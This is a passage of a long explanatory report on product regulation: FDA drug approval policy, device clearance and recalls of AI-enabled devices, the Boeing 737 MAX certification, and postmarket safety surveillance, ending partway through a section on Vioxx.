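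Carpenter shares some of the critics' concern. If testing is too slow or expensive, some drugs arrive late and others are never developed because the expected profit does not justify the trials. Undeveloped drugs are harder to count than late ones because no company applies to sell them.

The system also favours companies that have been through it before. Carpenter pointed out to Microsoft that the firm that invents and tests a drug is often not the one that takes it to market, because getting approval usually requires long experience with the FDA's rules. A small firm with a promising drug may have to sell it to a larger one or form a partnership. A regulator can reduce this advantage by publishing clear standards and offering early advice. The FDA asks companies to discuss their plans before Phase 3, when a newcomer can still correct a mistake cheaply.

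### Accelerated approval

Finding out whether a drug prolongs life can take years, and patients with a fatal disease may not have that long. Since 1992 the FDA has therefore offered accelerated approval, described in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. A company shows that its drug improves a surrogate endpoint, begins selling the drug, and runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit.

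The FDA also grants ordinary approval based on some surrogates, but only those that researchers have validated as predictors of benefit. For accelerated approval, a surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The company must still prove the drug's effect on the surrogate to the normal legal standard, so the added uncertainty is about whether that effect will improve patients' health.

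That link can fail badly. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in about 1,500 patients. The drugs corrected the heartbeat but increased the number of deaths, with 63 patients dying on the drugs and 26 on the placebo in groups of almost equal size.

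The results are mixed for cancer drugs, which account for most accelerated approvals. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, or 43%. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, in some cases because the drug had improved another surrogate, such as the time before the cancer grew. Seven of the other 26 uses still had no final outcome, so not all 26 are proven failures, but patients had taken these drugs for years without anyone knowing whether they helped.

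Trials are harder to complete once a drug is on sale, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval. This rule is sensible for any regulator that approves products on provisional evidence, but it is useful only if the regulator is also prepared to withdraw products that fail.

### One trial or two

The largest change of 2025 and 2026 was the FDA's move from two main trials to one as the default. In their February announcement, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, a senior colleague, called the older standard a "two-trial dogma", BioPharma Dive reported. They also acknowledged that requiring two trials had a strong theoretical basis as a way to reduce false positives, according to BioSpace's *It's Official*.

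In the example of 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, requiring two successful trials instead of one reduces the expected number of useless drugs that get through from about 22 to fewer than one. It also reduces the number of working drugs that pass from 90 to 81.

Makary defended the single-trial approach in an interview with STAT, saying that one properly designed trial can have the same statistical power as two. This is statistically correct. A single trial could match the error rates of the pair if it used a threshold of about 0.06% instead of 2.5%, and by a standard calculation it would need about a fifth fewer patients than the two trials together. However, a stricter threshold protects only against chance. If the trial enrolled unusual patients or its staff guessed who was taking the drug, a larger trial run in the same way would have the same fault. A second trial with different doctors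 and patients might reveal it.

The draft guide that followed in June is more cautious than the announcement. The FDA generally expects a company relying on one trial either to supply strong supporting evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or to have a trial that is "highly persuasive" by itself, with a clinically meaningful outcome such as survival, little missing data, and results that hold up across different kinds of patient. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), still reads the draft as making one trial plus supporting evidence the default. The draft was not for implementation when the FDA issued it, and it does not bind companies or the agency.

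The change began in practice long before the announcement. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 onward the most common number of supporting studies was one. A new default may therefore matter most in fields where two trials were still normal. Treatments for common diseases are the clearest case, because companies can find enough patients for a second trial and many people would take a useless drug if the agency approved it.

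Much of the criticism concerned how the agency made the change. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy. In BioSpace's *Just Agree to It*, Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's drug centre, described receiving a press release that already contained a quotation in his name and a request to agree to it.

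### Vouchers and other faster routes

In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, which offer chosen companies a decision within one or two months. *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five grounds for choosing a product. The three medical grounds are a public health crisis, an innovative treatment, and a large unmet need. The other two are making drugs in the United States and making them more affordable. Companies holding vouchers can submit parts of an application early and get more contact with reviewers. The agency listed nine approvals between December 2025 and July 2026, including a gene therapy for hereditary deafness.

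The FDA says its standards are unchanged and the usual review centre still makes the decision, after its reviewers discuss their findings with senior officials. Critics doubt reviewers can do the same work in so little time. Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*. Public Citizen's *The Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026) objects that Congress never authorised the scheme and that its criteria are unclear and have changed. A comment published by the consumer group CSPI (2026) opposes the selection process as politicised.

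The choice of products is the weaker part of the scheme. A regulator may have good reason to review a drug for an untreated disease first, since each month of delay harms its patients more. Building a factory in the United States does not make a drug's evidence easier to review. Using this criterion also lets officials hand out faster review as a reward, and the commissioner or a delegate makes the final selection. Pazdur said in January 2026 that the firewall between political appointees and review decisions had been breached (Sutter, 2026, *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*). Nobody has yet shown that a voucher led to a false approval, and most of the drugs have been on sale too briefly for anyone to know.

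Very rare diseases may never have enough patients for an ordinary trial. In February 2026 the FDA proposed a "plausible mechanism" route for treatments tailored to individuals, described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026). In October it announced a broader plan for more flexible reviews of rare disease drugs, according to Jensen's *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (2026). The agency has also tried to speed up the start of testing. RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* describes a proposed pilot in which outside institutions would help companies write and review plans for first human trials.

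Companies cannot easily plan around rules that change this quickly. Makary resigned in 2026, and in July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, told Congress that several of Makary's announcements had not been official policy. They included an article on rare disease treatments and another that called for randomised trials of certain cell therapies for cancer, which would have made approval harder. *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* (Al-Faruque, 2026) does not list the article on single trials among them. Diamantas has since left too, and Sara Brenner became acting commissioner at the start of December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). A trial that begins now may not finish for four years, so companies have to guess which standard will apply by then. Large firms can run a second trial as a precaution, but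 small ones often cannot.

### Signs that a gate is failing

An approval gate can keep all its procedures after test results have stopped affecting its decisions. The blog Live in the Future cites an analysis in *JAMA Internal Medicine* of 210 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2018 and 2021. Twenty-one had missed a main goal in a trial meant to support approval. In 62% of those cases, the agency pointed to success in other studies, which can be a sound reason. In a third of them, it relied on analyses devised after the results were known, which is a much weaker reason because a search through enough subgroups will usually find one that did well. The analysis covers only approved drugs, so it does not show how often a missed goal led to refusal. A regulator should publish that figure, along with its reasons whenever it approves a product that failed its main test.

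To judge its use of surrogates, the regulator should track the share of confirmatory trials that finish on time and show a benefit to patients. It needs a separate tally for each surrogate in each disease, because tumour shrinkage, for example, may predict survival well in one cancer and poorly in another. An average across all drugs would hide the surrogates it should stop accepting.

A drug regulator can have a backlog even when its official review times look healthy. The FDA had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs in November 2026, after layoffs and early retirements the year before, and drug developers were finding the agency harder to deal with, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. When staff are short, companies may wait months for advice before the official clock starts, and reviewers may meet a fixed deadline by checking less. Vouchers can also hide a backlog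 if the staff who produce a decision in two months are taken from other reviews. The agency could detect the backlog by recording how long companies without vouchers wait, from their first request for a meeting to the final decision.

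## Approving products that change after approval: devices and aircraft

Approval before release covers one version of a product, but makers usually change the product later. For the new version, a regulator can require full reapproval, accept it because it resembles a product already approved, or approve a range of changes in advance.

Full reapproval gives the most assurance, since the new version has to pass the same kinds of test as the old one, but it is slow. If a review takes six months and a company improves its software every month, users are always about six improvements behind. Some companies will leave a known flaw in place because fixing it would mean another application. Minssen told Microsoft that prescriptive rules for medical devices can discourage gradual improvements, and that this can put patients at risk. Minssen would keep strict testing for high-risk devices, particularly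 those that sustain life, sit inside the body or use new materials, provided the authorities have the money and staff to enforce it.

### Clearance by similarity

Minssen cited an estimate that about 2 million kinds of medical device are sold worldwide, from tongue depressors to pacemakers. No regulator could review them all the way it reviews drugs. In the United States, most devices that need the FDA's permission before sale go through 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ as long as the differences do not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness. The law does not require the maker to test the new device on patients.

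The FDA reserves premarket approval, its most demanding route, for the riskiest devices. Another route, De Novo, is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. Few AI-enabled devices use either. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 that reached the market between 1995 and 2023, 97% of them through a third route, 510(k).

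Once the FDA has cleared a device, another maker can use it as a predicate, so devices can form a chain in which each is compared with the one before it. Suppose a program finds 95% of fractures on X-rays, and the FDA treats a successor as equivalent if it finds no more than 2 percentage points fewer. If each new program uses the last one as its predicate, the fifth successor could find only 85%, even though every program in the chain met the standard. Lin and colleagues warn that small risks can accumulate in this way because many predicates never had rigorous clinical testing. About a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices that contained no AI.

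A chain can also pass on improvements, so decline isn't inevitable, but it has happened with serious results. DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, reached American patients through 510(k) without a clinical trial of its own. The company recalled it in 2010, after an unusually high number had failed within five years.

Recall counts alone are weak evidence of whether 510(k) is too lenient. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that most recalls of high-risk devices involve products that came through 510(k). But far more devices take that route than any other, so they would account for most recalls even if each one were no riskier than other devices. Comparing devices that had clinical testing with devices that did not is more useful.

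### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

AI-enabled devices, most of which read medical images, allow that comparison. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that makers had reported a clinical performance study for about half of the devices by the time of approval. For a quarter, makers said they had done none. Most of the studies used existing data, and only 2% involved a randomised trial.

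*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched such devices with recall records, as did studies by Ren and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues. A recall does not always take a product off the market, since the maker can often correct the fault without removing the device.

| Study | Devices | Devices recalled | Timing | Link with clinical testing |
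|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 43% of 182 recall events came within a year of clearance | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Median of 458 days from approval to recall | 7.8% recalled with no clinical study, 2.6% with one |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | Not reported | Not reported |

The studies found that recalls are uncommon, but their samples overlap heavily, so they do not confirm one another independently. Lee and colleagues put the share of recall events in the first year at about double the figure for all 510(k) devices, which suggests that clearance is missing faults that users soon discover. Lin and colleagues attribute three-quarters of the 113 recalls they counted to software problems, including flipped images and doses aimed at the wrong place.

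The link between recalls and missing clinical testing is weaker than the table suggests. Ren and colleagues' raw figures show a threefold gap, but much of it disappears once they account for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimate a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if the maker did no clinical study and 3.7% if it did one, with wide, overlapping uncertainty ranges. For devices whose records did not show whether there had been a study, the estimated risk was 1.39 times as high as for those with one, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 included no difference.

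Whether a device includes hardware matters more. Makers recalled 12% of the products that combined software with equipment and only 2% of standalone programs. Scanners can also fail physically, and Lin and colleagues list recalls for a cracked probe handle and for grease that left marks on head scans.

Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. They suggest that pressure from investors may lead to hasty launches. These companies may also sell more units, which would give users more chances to notice a fault. Neither Lee's team nor Ren's could adjust for how often doctors used each device. The studies give some support to requiring clinical tests before clearance, but they do not show how many recalls this would prevent. As an alternative, Lee and colleagues propose a clearance that expires unless the maker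 supplies confirmatory data. This would resemble accelerated approval for drugs, except that the clearance would end without the regulator having to act.

A low recall rate can also mean that nobody has noticed the faults. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 adverse-event reports from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. The other 800 or so devices either caused almost no trouble or caused trouble that almost nobody reported. None of the reports gave the location of the event. Babic and colleagues add that the FDA's category of "malfunction" suits a broken part better than a program that has become less accurate because a hospital's patients have changed.

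### Advance approval of changes

In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve changes to a device before the maker makes them. The company submits a change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises it, the company can make the listed changes without applying again. Plans are optional and open to any type of device, but the FDA has written its fullest advice for AI. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for three parts:

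- The planned modifications, described one by one. The maker also states whether people or software will make each change, and whether it will apply everywhere or vary between hospitals.
- The method of validating them. This covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, test it and release the update, with the pass marks fixed in advance.
- An impact assessment, which sets out the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

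The FDA's examples include a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, which can be fatal if they end in a lung. The program moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The maker wants to retrain it on new images so that it catches more misplaced tubes, and to make it work with more models of X-ray machine. The example appears in Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a consultancy's transcript of the version of the guidance that the FDA replaced in August 2025. It includes no figures, so suppose that the original program catches 85% of misplaced tubes and the maker is aiming for 90%.

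In the plan, the maker describes how it will gather new X-rays and who will decide whether each tube is misplaced. It sets aside some images for testing, preferably from hospitals that supplied no training images, and keeps them from the developers. In the impact assessment, the maker might note that a more sensitive program could raise more false alarms, so that urgent cases wait behind harmless ones. It would therefore set a limit on false alarms as well as a target for detecting misplaced tubes.

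The maker tests the program after retraining it. If the program catches 270 of 300 misplaced tubes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 93%, so the improvement on 85% is probably real. If it catches 90 of 100, the same share, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%, and the maker cannot rule out that the rate is still 85%. Using a test too often can also make it less reliable. If developers try ten retrained programs on the same 300 images and keep the best, part of its score will be luck, so the FDA asks how the maker will guard against this.

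If the program passes, the maker releases it, updates the labelling and files the results in its own records. If it fails, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

The permission covers only the changes described in the plan. If the maker uses the same X-rays to teach the program to spot a collapsed lung, it needs a new application, even if the program does so just as accurately, because the plan did not mention that change. A planned change also needs a new application if the maker departs from the agreed method. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains a program that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its plan, so it can no longer release the update without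 review.

Change control plans also partly solve the problem of chains. The maker compares each update with both the original device and the latest version, which would reveal a series of small losses. FDA staff explained in a January 2025 webinar that a competitor using the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes made under the plan. However, if the maker later obtains a new clearance for the updated device, that version can become a predicate too.

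The main weakness is that the maker runs the test and decides whether the program has passed. The FDA does not intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan, although it can inspect the company's records and take legal action if the company departed from the plan. None of the three recall studies compares devices with and without plans, so nobody yet knows how well the plans work.

### Monitoring devices in use

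Because a program can lose accuracy even without an update, FDA draft guidance quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* recommends that makers generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release. In September 2025 the agency asked for practical ways to measure how AI-enabled devices perform in use and suggested that systematic monitoring was becoming more relevant, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Industry groups replied that their existing quality controls, such as complaint handling, should be enough, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Complaints work for faults that users can see, but a radiologist who relies on a program to flag urgent scans may not notice that it has begun to miss a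 few more of them.

In August, the FDA (2026) released a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. According to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), which supports the approach, the FDA would sort these devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. The discussion paper received more than 500 comments. In December, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reported that the FDA had contracted for a system to monitor AI-enabled devices in use. The agency has authorised more than 1,600 of these devices and has had no central way to track their performance.

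### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators also approve new versions based on their similarity to old ones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each aircraft design, and a maker that changes a design can apply to amend the old certificate instead of seeking a new one. The changed parts, and any parts they affect, generally have to meet current rules, while the rest can follow older rules.

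Boeing took this route with the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017 as a variant of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. This saved Boeing money and let airlines move pilots from the previous 737 without training them in a simulator. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to play down the differences between the MAX and the previous 737.

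The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. In the original design, MCAS acted only in certain high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when readings of both the wing's angle to the oncoming air and the force on the aircraft were unusual, and it could move the tail surface by no more than 0.6 degrees.

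In 2016, test flights revealed a similar handling problem at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to deal with it, removed the force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from a single angle sensor could now trigger the software, which could act again each time the pilots corrected it.

Boeing's safety analysis depended on pilots recognising the problem and reacting within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the simulator tests behind the analysis had not reproduced a false sensor reading or the confusing set of alarms it would trigger. False readings were too rare to expect in ordinary test flights, but engineers could have simulated one in an afternoon.

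The FAA was badly placed to catch the mistake. It has long authorised employees of aircraft makers to check designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything itself. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had grown more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. The FAA had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about the change, though a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

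On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of an existing emergency procedure. That December the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing corrected the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way and killed 157 people, bringing the total deaths to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States did so on 13 March, after most other countries.

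The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once per event and cannot overpower the pilots. The FAA also required simulator training. In December 2020 Congress ordered makers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, including changes made during certification. It let the FAA approve the company employees who check designs on the agency's behalf. It also barred the FAA from delegating the certification of critical features before reviewing the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react.

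The review of a change that Boeing made late in development failed. No single group at the FAA considered the larger movement, the single sensor and the missing training together. The variant route was not solely to blame. Earlier versions of the 737 were approved through it and had good safety records, partly because they kept parts that had already flown for millions of hours. An application for a new certificate would have relied on similar assumptions about pilots, and Boeing employees would still have done many of the checks.

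### Choosing rules for changes

The regulator first has to define a significant change. A good rule would require review when a change gives the product more power to act, removes a safeguard, brings in new users or undermines an assumption behind the original tests. Under the FDA's guidance, for example, the maker of a program that helps doctors assess skin lesions must submit a new application before offering it directly to patients. Such a rule would work better than one based on the size of the edit, since raising a limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees takes very little new code. The rule should also cover small changes that add up. A regulator could require a full review once a product's performance has moved a set distance from that of the version it originally approved. Developers of AI models update them often, so they would need such a rule too.

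In practice, the maker nearly always decides first whether a change meets the definition. This is reasonable for most changes, because the maker knows the product best and a regulator could not review them all. The regulator can check a random sample of the changes that the maker judged minor, and penalise the maker for any it should have submitted. The regulator should keep the decision for itself where one wrong judgement could kill many people. If it delegates any of these checks, the employees who do them must be able to contact the regulator directly and be protected from their managers. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

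Different people at the FAA knew different things about MCAS, which is a reason to keep one current safety assessment that every reviewer uses, with a version number and a list of changes since the last approval. The FDA already puts the title and version of a change control plan in its authorisation letter. The record should include both failed and successful tests. It should also show which version each user had and when, so that an investigator can check whether the latest update caused a reported harm and the maker can return to the previous version if necessary.

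## Finding harm after release: medicines and vehicles

Regulators often discover serious risks only after they have approved a medicine. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing and colleagues followed, for a median of almost 12 years, 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. They counted 3 safety withdrawals, 59 safety communications and 61 new boxed warnings, the most serious kind of warning on an American drug label. These events affected 71 of the medicines, or 32%. The median time from approval to a medicine's first event was 4.2 years.

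The rate of events was about twice as high for drugs with accelerated approval, and almost twice as high for those the FDA approved just before a review deadline. Reviewers may have rushed to meet the deadline, or difficult applications may take longer. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

Later safety actions are even more common among cancer drugs with accelerated approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports them for 36 of the 52 such drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2020, half of them within 2.2 years. But this count includes ordinary additions to the label's warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out. Only six of the drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

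A later warning can make a good drug safer by telling doctors who should avoid it, so a warning does not prove that the drug should not have been approved. The number of warnings also depends on how hard people look for harm. Regulators have five main ways to look for it, and the stronger ones generally cost more.

### Voluntary reports

The cheapest method is to let doctors and patients report suspected harm. The FDA runs one such system for drugs and, with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), another for vaccines, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Voluntary reports work best for an unusual illness that follows soon after a dose, because a doctor is likely to suspect the product. They work badly for common illnesses, since a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to blame an arthritis pill.

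Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often. A regulator cannot correct for this by multiplying the reports by a fixed number, because the share of reactions that people report changes with publicity and with the age of the drug.

Reporting systems also do not record how many people used the product without trouble, so they cannot give a rate of harm. Analysts partly get around this by comparing reports with one another. The proportional reporting ratio is:

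PRR = share of the product's reports that mention the event ÷ share of other products' reports that mention it

*Profiling COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events by Statistical and Ontological Analysis* applied this to VAERS reports up to the end of 2021. Blood clots appeared in 992 reports about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, or 1.56% of its total, and in 1,708 reports about Pfizer's, or 0.53%. The ratios were 6.84 and 2.45, so the Johnson & Johnson vaccine had the stronger signal despite having fewer clot reports.

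A high ratio is only a reason to investigate. By the end of 2021, news coverage had linked the Johnson & Johnson vaccine to clots, which probably encouraged people to report them. Many of the other vaccines in VAERS go mainly to children, who rarely have clots, and this could raise the ratio for any vaccine given mostly to adults.

### Six cases in 6.8 million doses

The Johnson & Johnson vaccine also shows that voluntary reporting can work quickly. The FDA authorised it on 27 February 2021. By 13 April, Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, and VAERS had received six reports of a rare combination of a clot in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48 who fell ill 6 to 13 days after vaccination.

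The clots alone might not have attracted attention. Some estimates put their normal frequency at about 15 per million people a year, or about four cases in any two weeks among 6.8 million people. The cases stood out because the patients also had low platelet counts, which do not usually accompany clots. European doctors had also seen similar cases after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses related technology, as Shay, Gee and colleagues (2021) note in *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*.

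The CDC and FDA recommended a pause that day and lifted it ten days later, on 23 April. The pause gave them time to look for more cases and to warn doctors not to use heparin, a standard clot treatment that could make this condition worse. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021) set out the resulting advice in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*. By then the rate was about 7 cases per million doses among women aged 18 to 49 and less than 1 per million among older women. The CDC's advisers judged that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks, and vaccination resumed with a warning.

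The six reports covered only a small part of the harm. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* counted 54 people who developed clots with low platelets after vaccination between March and August 2021, and concluded that the evidence supported a causal link. Thirty-nine of them had been vaccinated before the pause. Some of the 39 fell ill only after it began, and doctors had not recognised or reported other cases. The later count also included clots outside the brain.

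The first reports implied a rate of about 0.9 cases per million doses. *Thrombotic and Thromboembolic Complications After Vaccination Against COVID-19* reports that Americans had received more than 14.3 million doses by September, so 54 cases imply a rate of almost 4 per million. A regulator should therefore treat an early rate from voluntary reports as a minimum. In December 2021 the CDC's advisers recommended other vaccines over this one. The FDA restricted its use in May 2022, by which time it had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths.

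Larger trials would have been an impractical way to find this risk. About 22,000 people received the vaccine in the main trial, so at 4 cases per million, the chance of seeing even one case was about 8%. One man developed such a clot, and the company paused the trial in October 2020, but a single case was not enough to establish a link.

### Mandatory reports and registries

Mandatory reporting makes it harder for a company to hide harm. In the United States, a drug maker that learns of a serious reaction not listed on the label must tell the FDA within 15 days. But the company can report only what doctors and patients tell it, so most harm they don't recognise goes unreported. Companies also have reason to report even doubtful cases, which adds many weak and duplicate reports to the database.

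A registry lists everyone who receives a product, or everyone with a certain disease, and follows them over time, so it provides the count of users that reporting systems lack. Joint registries in Australia and Britain revealed how often DePuy's ASR XL hip implant was failing. In the British data, about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, several times the usual rate. The United States had no national joint registry at the time. A surgeon who had fitted 20 of the implants would typically have seen only two or three failures over five years and could easily have blamed them on bad luck.

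Registries are good at finding slow harms if the organisers track patients for long enough. The results can mislead if patients who do badly stop attending follow-up appointments, or if surgeons choose one implant for younger, more active people, who wear out any joint faster. A registry also measures only what its designers decided to record, so a joint registry that counts repeat operations will miss patients who live with the pain instead of having another operation.

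### Active searches of health records

A regulator can search records that hospitals and insurers already keep instead of waiting for reports. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system for doing so. The agency ran a pilot and then launched the full system, Sentinel, in 2016. It covers more than 100 million Americans, whose records stay with their insurers and health systems. These organisations convert their data to a common format, and the FDA sends them a program that, for example, finds everyone who began taking a drug and counts later hospital stays for bleeding. Each runs the program behind its own firewall and usually returns only summary results.

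Searching health data can correct a false impression from voluntary reports. After the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding in patients taking the drug. Doctors had known for decades that the older drug warfarin causes bleeding, so they had less reason to report cases linked to it. When the FDA searched Sentinel's pilot data, it found that bleeding in the brain or gut was 1.8 to 2.6 times as common among new users of warfarin as among new users of dabigatran.

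But that search did not fully adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2014 the FDA published a more careful comparison of 134,000 older Medicare patients. Dabigatran users had fewer strokes, less bleeding in the brain and fewer deaths, but more serious bleeding in the gut. The quick search had correctly indicated that the reports exaggerated the danger, but it had not detected the higher risk of gut bleeding.

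The main weakness of such searches is confounding, because people who take a drug may already be sicker than those who do not, as with insulin. Analysts reduce this bias by comparing new users of two drugs for the same disease and matching them on age, illnesses and other medicines. Insurance records also miss most drugs that people buy without a prescription, and they often end when someone changes insurer, which makes harms that develop slowly hard to track.

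### Repeated testing

A regulator that gets new data every week will want to check it every week, but each check is another chance for a harmless product to look dangerous. If analysts test once at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they test the growing data at five equally spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. With ten tests it is 19%, and with 20 it is 25%. The chance would rise faster if each test used entirely new data.

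The remedy is to set a stricter threshold for each look. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% over ten looks, analysts can require a result that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time at each look. They can also start with a very strict threshold, when there is little data, and relax it later. This suits an expensive trial that nobody wants to stop too early, but it is riskier for safety monitoring because it makes an early alarm harder to raise.

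The CDC has used a method developed by the statistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues to check vaccine records every week. Let *c* be the number of cases so far and *μ* the number expected if the vaccine is harmless. When *c* is larger than *μ*, the analysts calculate:

*c* ln(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*)

This score rises as the number of cases climbs further above the number expected. The analysts decide in advance how long to monitor, which sets the score needed for an alarm. If they plan to continue until they would expect ten cases by chance, an alarm requires a score of about 3.47. Suppose they would have expected five cases by now. Ten cases would be enough to raise an alarm in a single test at the 5% level, but they give a score of only 1.9. Under weekly monitoring, an alarm requires 12 cases.

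Waiting for those two extra cases delays the alarm but reduces the number of false alarms. The calculation also requires an accurate value of *μ*. If the normal rate of the illness is twice what the analysts assumed, a harmless vaccine will probably trigger a false alarm eventually.

Monitoring more illnesses produces more false alarms. If the CDC tracked 20 illnesses for a harmless vaccine, with a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, it would expect one false alarm on average. So an alarm should normally lead to an investigation, such as a check of patients' medical notes, before anyone restricts the product. If investigations take few resources, the regulator can use a looser threshold for alarms.

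### Vioxx

Vioxx was harder to monitor than the Johnson & Johnson vaccine because it raised the risk of a common illness. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach. In 2000, Merck had the results of the VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. The published paper counted only 17 of the 20, and the journal's editors later criticised the omission.

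Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. But to explain the results, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The FDA added the findings to the drug's label in April 2002.

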